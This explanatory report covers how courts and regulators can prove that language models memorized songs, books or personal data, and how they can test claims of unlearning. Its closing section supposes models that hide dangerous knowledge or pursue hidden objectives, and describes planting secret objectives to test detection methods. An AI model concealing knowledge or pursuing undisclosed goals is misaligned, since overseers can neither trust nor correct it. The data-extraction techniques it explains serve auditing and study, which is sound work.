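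Many developers lack the expertise to run these attacks, so on June 26, 2025, CNIL and three partners announced an 18-month project to build shared testing software. According to CNIL's *PANAME* (2025), the French center of expertise for platform regulation (PEReN) is writing most of the code, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI advises on attacks, and a research program called IPoP leads the scientific work. The partners asked for volunteer testers in early 2026. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) scheduled testing to start on April 13 and the software to be published in autumn 2026.

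Volunteers state on the application form whether the software could use their model's internal values, such as its gradients, and whether they could supply comparable models trained on other data. The strongest tests need this white-box access or comparison models, and outsiders seldom have either.

In August 2026, CNIL updated a tool for tracing which open-weight models derive from which others (CNIL, *AI*, 2026). If an expert finds someone's data in one model, the tool could help identify later versions that may have inherited it. CNIL's 2026 program also includes further guidance on AI models, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

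### California's test of what a system can output

California's AB 1008, a bill to amend the state's privacy law, originally provided that personal information can exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks". Industry groups objected that weights are mathematical values containing no personal data, and that companies could not search them to answer requests for access or deletion. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that models can recite their training data and are a form of compression. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records the compromise, which replaced the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The governor signed the bill on September 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative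 Session Roundup*.

The new wording avoids the dispute over what weights contain, but it creates one over the meaning of "system", which the law does not define and which could include the filters and web search around a model. Francis and colleagues note that a legislative analysis suggested four ways to comply with a deletion request: filtering inputs and outputs, leaving the person out of the training data, retraining the model not to give the information, or editing the parameters directly. On this reading, a company could comply by filtering while the weights still encode the data. The state's privacy agency and attorney general have the power to clarify this.

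The California law also covers less information than the GDPR, because it exempts much of what is publicly available. The bill would originally have removed that exemption for data that companies scrape from websites, but Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the change. A politician's birth date in a newspaper may therefore fall outside the California law, though the GDPR covers it.

### When a model gets a birth date right

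Suppose someone asks a chatbot when Anna Keller, an invented local politician, was born, and it correctly answers March 14, 1971. There are four likely explanations.

| Explanation | What further tests would find |
|---|---|
| The chatbot looked it up, or the prompt contained it | The correct answer disappears in a new chat with web search off |
| Lucky guess | Different dates when someone repeats the question |
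| Inference from other facts | Correct answers about as often for people whose dates were not in the training data |
| Memorization | Correct answers much more often for people whose dates were in the training data |

If Keller's biography mentions when she left school, the model can narrow her birth date to about two years, or 730 days, which makes a correct guess more likely. One correct answer about a person chosen in advance would still be good evidence that the model did more than guess. But an auditor who asked about 1,000 such people would have about a 75 percent chance of getting at least one correct answer by luck.

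Inference can also give an exact birth date, as when an article dated March 14, 2021 congratulates Keller on turning 50 that day. More often, other facts make some dates only slightly more likely than others.

To distinguish inference from memorization, an expert needs a control group of people whose birth dates were not in the training data but who resemble Keller in age, job and amount of web coverage. An outsider can rarely confirm that a date was missing. A developer can create a control group by randomly choosing half of the people, deleting their birth dates and the articles that reveal them, and training a smaller comparison model on the remaining data. Random selection should make the two groups otherwise alike.

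Suppose the comparison model gives the correct date for 60 of 200 people whose dates it was trained on, and for 2 of 200 controls. Guessing and inference account for about 2 of the 60 correct answers, and memorization for the rest. If the model instead gives the correct date for 40 controls, memorization explains about a third of the 60. These results describe the comparison model, and a larger model trained on the same data may memorize more.

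An attacker with the weights can also extract a birth date that the chatbot seldom states. They enter "Anna Keller was born on", calculate the probability of each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century, and pick the most probable. An expert must already have the hidden book's text to calculate its probability, but a birth date has so few possible values that an attacker can try them all without knowing the right one. The attacker cannot be sure that the most probable date is correct, but the EDPB's test expressly covers probabilistic extraction.

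Proof that the model inferred Keller's birth date would defeat a claim of memorization, but it might not make the model anonymous. The EDPB recognizes that a model may output inaccurate personal data because it inferred the data statistically. It also wants evidence that no output relates to people whose data the developer used in training. If Keller is one of them, even a wrong birth date could count as such an output. Copyright law has no equivalent, since a model that writes the wrong lyrics has not reproduced the song.

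### Who has to prove what

A copyright claimant has to prove that the work is in the weights, but under the EDPB's approach, a developer that trained on personal data and claims its model is anonymous has to show that the data is, for practical purposes, absent. An inconclusive experiment can therefore help a developer in a copyright dispute and hurt it in a data protection one. For example, neither side's expert could get more than 50 tokens of the plaintiffs' books out of Llama, which favored Meta. A data protection authority could treat such a result as insufficient evidence that a model is anonymous.

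Experts in the two kinds of case also have to guard against different mistakes. A claimant's expert has to keep the false-positive rate low, because the claimant loses if the match could be a coincidence. A developer's expert has to show that the tests would have found personal data if it were there. The expert can do this by adding invented people with random birth dates to the training data and then trying to recover the dates. If the attacks recover 30 of 1,000 dates, then real people whose details appear equally often face a risk of about 3 percent from those attacks, or slightly less after allowing for lucky guesses.

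The reversed burden has limits. The EDPB says an authority may find a breach of accountability, the duty to be able to demonstrate compliance, if it cannot confirm that a developer took effective measures. That finding concerns the developer's evidence and does not establish that the weights hold Keller's birth date. The consequences are also milder than in copyright, because a developer whose model holds personal data may still operate it lawfully if it has a legal basis and respects people's rights. Developers of large language models trained on the open web may therefore find it easier to accept that the GDPR applies than to prove that their models are anonymous.

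### Proposed changes to the definition of personal data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes as an effort to cut companies' compliance costs. Under one amendment, data would not have counted as personal for an organization that could not reasonably identify the person it described, even if another organization could. This would make little difference to Keller's birth date, because the model produces it in response to her name. It could matter more for the hospital's model, if the company using it could not link a medical report to a patient.

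The EU's member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, add standards for pseudonymization (replacing names with codes) and make AI training easier, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They agreed on this negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* that the position creates "massive loopholes for AI". Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, and the current definition applies until the EU adopts a change.

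## Auditing a model's internals and proving that something was removed

GEMA based its case against OpenAI on the chatbot's answers and had to infer from them what the weights contained. The European Commission now has the legal power to demand a model's weights and examine them. Such access would answer some of the questions that courts have had to settle by inference. It would also help with the harder problem of proving that something was removed. Munich judges ordered OpenAI and Suno to stop storing songs in their models, so a developer that wants to keep such a model in use has to show that the songs are gone.

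### The AI Act's evaluation power

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 92 of the Act lets the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, evaluate one to investigate systemic risks. The office may also evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information the developer supplied is insufficient. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code". A developer that refuses can be fined.

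Source code reveals little about memorization because it is the program that runs the weights, not the weights themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes beyond source code, listing access to the weights, the computers that host the model, and the system's internal state while it runs, which examiners may also modify. Examiners can be given all the access that the developer's employees have. The list does not name training data, although employee-level access could include it.

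The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the examiners do. This protects the test, because a developer that sees the prompts could block them, as Stability AI blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with AI companies, and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. This may leave few candidates, because many of the people who know the subject best work for AI companies or recently did. The developer can object to an expert. If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the developer's outside technical experts can see the documents on file under confidentiality terms. The developer can therefore check the evidence, but only after the examiners have finished.

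The rules took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 24 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up these requests with evaluations, which suggests that none had begun.

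Article 92 will not settle GEMA's lawsuits, because the AI Office decides whether to evaluate a model and a songwriter cannot require it to. The implementing rules also protect business secrets and contain no procedure for passing results to private litigants. They are useful to courts as an example of the access an examiner needs.

### What each level of access reveals

| Access | What it allows an examiner to do | What it leaves open |
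|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Show that a prompt produces the text | Whether a failure is due to the prompt, a filter, refusal training or the weights |
| Token probabilities | Measure text that the model almost never produces, and compare it with controls | Whether other prompts would raise the probability |
| Weights | Bypass filters, choose any selection rule, retrain or compress a copy | Where the model learned the text |
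| Training data | Count copies of the work and find controls the model never saw | Whether the model memorized the work |
| Saved versions | Compare the model before and after a change | What happened between the saved versions |

The main advantage of having the weights is that an examiner can experiment on a copy of the model, for example by retraining it, which is impossible with only the model's output probabilities. Such experiments matter most when the model no longer produces the disputed text.

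An examiner can use training data and saved versions of a model to investigate why it assigns a high probability to a particular text. If a model gives a song's second verse a high probability, and a version saved before it was trained on the song does not, the verse's predictability is a poor explanation. To test whether the song was later removed, the examiner also needs a version saved after that training but before the removal, to check that the test can detect the song at all.

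Litigation can also provide some of this access. In New York, the publishers' experts prompted unreleased OpenAI models using settings that ordinary users don't have. German litigants have no general right to that kind of disclosure, even though German courts have ordered developers to stop storing songs. The difference in access between an official examiner and a private claimant is therefore largest in Germany.

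### Blocking a text and removing it

A developer can delete the model and train a new one without the songs. This is the most convincing form of removal, because the evidence is in the training records rather than in a failure to find the songs in the model. But retraining a large model is extremely expensive. Machine unlearning is a cheaper method that tries to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights.

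*K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes unlearning methods that update the weights from methods that act while the model runs, for example by corrupting the prompt or filtering the model's reasoning. Methods in the second group leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot satisfy an order against storing lyrics, though they may satisfy an order against reproducing them in answers.

Methods that change the weights usually start from two collections: text to forget and text to keep. One common method, gradient difference, runs training backward on the first and forward on the second. It adjusts the weights to reduce

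−(error on the text to forget) + α × (error on the text to keep)

The first term makes the unwanted text less probable. The second protects the rest of the model, and the developer sets its importance with α. If α is zero, the method is plain gradient ascent, which tends to ruin the model.

Making a text improbable is not the same as removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a stricter definition. Suppose that a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Removal is complete if the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different had the true answer been 1949. In mathematical terms,

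I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For a song, the definition means that nobody could learn anything about the second verse by studying the weights. This standard is strict and suits only details that could not be inferred from the other information in the weights.

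### Text that returned at lower precision

Companies often compress a finished model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values (16 at 4 bits per weight). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning. They applied several unlearning methods to a model trained on the Harry Potter novels, gave it the beginnings of passages, and scored how closely its continuations matched the books, with 100 being a perfect match.

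| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing behavior on text to keep | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference optimization, with training on text to keep | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on text to keep | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
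| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Negative preference optimization treats the novels as examples of bad answers. With the methods that try to protect the rest of the model, models retained an average of 21 percent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83 percent when compressed to 4 bits. Gradient ascent alone kept the knowledge from returning after compression, but it had made the model useless, since the model also scored zero on questions about the material it was supposed to keep.

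Rounding explains the result. The distance between neighboring values is

step = largest weight ÷ 2^(bits − 1)

If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 35. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so compression erases the change. At 8 bits, they round to different values. Developers keep unlearning changes small to avoid damaging the model, which makes the changes easy to erase. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) estimate that the typical change in a Llama model with eight billion parameters can be only about two millionths, while the smallest 4-bit step is several hundred times larger.

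The model trained without the novels scored 14.3, because any fluent continuation shares some words with the original. The first unlearned model scored 13.0, and a court shown that score might reasonably have concluded that the model no longer held the novels. With its weights stored at 4 bits, however, it scored more than five times as high as the model trained without the novels.

Compression does not always bring the material back. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a test on a six-billion-parameter model in which retraining restored the forgotten knowledge but 4-bit quantization and altered prompts did not. Unlearning can also be designed to survive compression. Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to selected parts of the network, which kept one method's score after compression at 16.4, when it had otherwise risen to 75.6. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens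 of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports substantial further improvement. An examiner should still run the compression test, which takes little compute, but passing it is weak evidence of removal.

### Text and facts that returned after retraining

Retraining is a stronger test, but if an examiner retrains a model on a song and the model then reproduces it, the examiner may have taught the song to the model again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others. They chose facts, such as the years of unrelated historical events, where knowing one does not help in guessing another. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on 628 questions, and tested it on 157 others.

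For knowledge from the model's main training, retraining restored at least 88 percent of the original accuracy after every removal method tested, except where the method had badly damaged the model. The retraining data did not contain the answers, so most of them must have remained in the weights. The figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that knows nothing can still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. If the original accuracy was 80 percent, 88 percent of that is 70.4 percent. Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the model would have recovered about 83 percent of its advantage over guessing.

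The same approach can recover exact wording. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes a model that had memorized an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. The researchers used unlearning to suppress the excerpt, then trained the model further on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione written by a GPT model. None of this new text came from the excerpt, yet the model again produced passages from it word for word. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also reports that harmless training data tends to revive forgotten content. It identifies the right comparison as a model retrained without that content, which should not recover it.

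Users of open-weight models routinely retrain them for their own purposes, so a user could bring back a song without trying to.

An unlearning method that performs well before retraining may not perform well after it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), on three of the models tested, retraining restored the most knowledge for the methods that had looked best beforehand. Methods that had changed almost nothing showed almost no recovery because there was no lost knowledge to restore, and some models that unlearning had badly damaged also did not recover. A low recovery figure means little unless the expert also reports how much the model had forgotten and whether it still works.

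### When the least likely answer is the right one

Some unlearning methods hide information that an examiner can recover without retraining the model. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people and trained two models to memorize their birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They then applied unlearning to some of these details and tried to recover them from the models' token probabilities.

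Canadian postcodes alternate letters and digits, so the researchers considered only letters or only digits at each step. Instead of the most probable character they took the least probable:

next character = the allowed character with the lowest probability

After one method, a form of gradient ascent, the model answered direct questions with nonsense that contained no postcode. The reversed rule recovered up to 97 percent of the supposedly forgotten postcodes. Random guessing would get about 7 percent of the characters right. The exact percentage is uncertain because the forgotten postcodes belonged to only five people, but chance cannot explain the result.

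The method works because gradient ascent pushes the true answer to the bottom of the ranking. A model that had never seen the postcode would not be expected to rank it there. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by testing the reversed rule on a model trained without the forgotten details, where it did no better than chance. Unlearning may itself add some of the information the rule recovers, because it uses the forgotten text to decide which tokens to push down.

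Another method trained the model to say that it did not know. The researchers then applied the ordinary rule of taking the most probable digits, limited to those that could form a birth year. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.03, which showed that the model had kept the answers and learned only to decline the question. Quantization alone recovered little in these experiments, so again no single test can certify removal.

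To decide where to look, an examiner has to know which unlearning method the developer used. An examiner who searches both ends of the ranking and reports whichever matches has two chances of finding a match by coincidence, so the protocol should state in advance which end to search for each method.

### Removing a song that is everywhere

Most unlearning experiments start with a complete list of the text to forget, but a court order names only a song, so the developer has to find the text. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how to do this, using 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. They found pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Versions of the text appeared on lyrics sites and in a computer program, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich.

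The researchers searched for text that overlapped with 50 chosen works and passed the results to an unlearning method. They then counted the passages that each model could still reproduce with a probability of at least 0.1 percent. With one keyword search, the number fell by an average of 21.4 percent for the 50 works and by 23.4 percent for works they had not tried to remove. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 28.9 and 51.2 percent. When they instead gave the method the exact passages they would later test, it suppressed nearly all of them, but it also suppressed other works and made some models worse at unrelated tasks.

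An examiner can use this side effect as a warning sign. If Suno's six songs disappeared from its model along with hundreds of other famous songs, the model would most likely have become worse at reciting in general, rather than the developer having found and removed six melodies.

The 0.1 percent threshold that Jha and colleagues use to measure extraction is also too high to prove removal. If unlearning lowers the probability of a 50-token passage from 50 percent to 0.01 percent, the passage counts as suppressed, but its probability is still far above 10⁻²¹, the highest threshold for memorization in the book comparisons.

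Scattered copies are also a problem when a developer retrains a model from scratch. If the developer deletes every lyrics page but misses quotations elsewhere in the data, the new model may memorize the chorus too.

### A test for removal

To test whether a song is gone, an examiner looks for any remaining difference from a model that never saw it. The comparison can be a model retrained without the song or, at lower cost, unseen songs as matched controls. The examiner would fix the following steps before seeing any results:

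1. Preserve the version from before the removal, the version after it, and a record of the method used.
2. Check that the test finds the song in the old version.
3. Measure the song and the controls in the new version, at full and reduced precision and with both long and short prompts.
4. Retrain copies on related material that contains none of the song, and measure again.
5. Give the other side the versions, prompts and settings so that it can repeat the test.

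The removed song should be neither unusually easy to extract nor unusually improbable compared with songs the model has never seen. Unusually low probabilities were what exposed the postcodes. With 199 controls, a song the model had never seen would have a 1 percent chance of ranking first or last among the 200, so such a rank would be good evidence that some trace remains.

A middling rank is weaker evidence that nothing remains, because the test may have missed a remaining trace. The examiner can estimate how often that happens by having the developer hide other songs without removing them. If retraining brings back 18 of 20 hidden songs, the test detects hiding about 90 percent of the time, and a negative result cuts the odds that the disputed song survives to about a tenth of what they were before the test. This assumes that the developer hid the other songs in the same way as any remaining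 trace of the disputed song, which nobody can guarantee.

As with privacy tests, a pass shows only that the examiner's attacks failed. A court that accepts a pass would need to say what happens if a better attack later recovers the song.

### Finding the weights that hold a text

If an expert could identify the weights that store a song, the developer could erase them and the court could check that they were gone. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for such weights in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They found that memorization of whole paragraphs is spread over many layers and components, but not evenly. Gradients, which indicate how strongly each weight affects a text, were larger in the lower layers for memorized paragraphs than for other paragraphs. One component in a low layer, an attention head that focuses on rare words, seemed especially involved.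 By retraining only the weights with large gradients, they could make the model unlearn the paragraphs.

These findings support OpenAI's argument in Munich that no separate group of numbers represents a song, but not its conclusion that the song is absent. They also do not amount to a forensic test, because a difference between groups of paragraphs is not enough to classify one disputed paragraph. An expert would need to know how often text the model was not trained on shows the same pattern.

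Sadhu and colleagues propose a score for whether unlearning has dismantled the part of a network responsible for certain knowledge. They first estimate how much each connection in that part contributes to the right answers, then repeat the estimate after unlearning:

score = total change in the contributions ÷ total size of the original contributions

A score near zero means the connections still work as before, even if the model now refuses to answer. A score around one means unlearning has dismantled them. In a test on hazardous biology knowledge, the unlearning method scored 1.143. Editing a randomly chosen part of the same size still produced a score of 0.743.

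That control shows why the score is not yet sufficient evidence on its own in court. An expert who reported 0.74 without the control might persuade a judge that the developer had erased the right weights, even though an edit in an arbitrary place can produce the same score. Sadhu and colleagues warn that a high score may reflect general damage. The test also used multiple-choice questions, not the text of a song, and a network may be able to produce a text by more than one route.

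For now, evidence of where a model stores a text is best used to support other evidence. A developer that offers it as proof of removal should also show that the text does not return after retraining.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden objectives

Regulators may want to know more about a model than which texts it holds. A model may have dangerous knowledge that it does not reveal when asked, or it may tend to pursue goals other than those its developer says it should. The AI Office is considering how to examine models for systemic risks of this kind. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, 2026, invited proposals on embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work with employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office plans a workshop for January 2027.

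Detecting hidden knowledge is fairly similar to the copyright problem, because both have a right answer to compare against. The retraining test was designed to detect such knowledge. If an examiner retrains a model and restores its ability to answer unseen questions about dangerous viruses, this shows that the knowledge was in the weights, provided the retraining did not supply it.

An examiner looking for a hidden objective has no original text to compare with the model's output. If a shopping assistant seems to favor one manufacturer, the examiner can show it thousands of pairs of identical products with the brand names swapped at random, and measure how often the name alone changes its advice. This gives a sound estimate of the bias, with an error rate, but does not establish why the bias exists. The developer may have rewarded sales of that brand, or the model may have learned from reviews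 that the brand is reliable. Both would produce the same answers in the test, so the examiner may need training records or earlier versions of the model to choose between them.

The calculations that make a long quotation such strong evidence also can't be done for a model's objective, because nobody can list every objective that would fit a set of answers and give each a probability. One output can prove that a model memorized a verse, but a claim about its objective needs a pattern across many situations, including some that the examiner chose before forming a theory.

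Other safeguards from copyright evidence also apply here. Examiners can measure a method's reliability by having someone else train a model with a secret objective, then using the method to try to identify that objective. The trial should include models with no planted objective as controls. If examiners reported a hidden objective in 3 of 20 controls, their false-positive rate would be about 15 percent. They should write down in advance what counts as a correct description, because a vague one, such as "it tries to please people", could fit almost any chatbot.

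The other side needs the exact model version and the prompts to repeat the work, but confidentiality makes it harder for embedded evaluators to provide them than for researchers who study open-weight models. In its call, the AI Office asks when a company could redact or delay embedded evaluators' reports, and whether a report should state if the missing material affects its conclusions.

Planted objectives may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. Deeb and Roger found a similar difference for knowledge, where tests on facts taught in a separate, later stage could make unlearning look more robust than it was for facts from a model's main training. An examiner who has found only planted objectives therefore has a measured error rate only for those, and a court or regulator would have to decide how far to trust that rate for other objectives.
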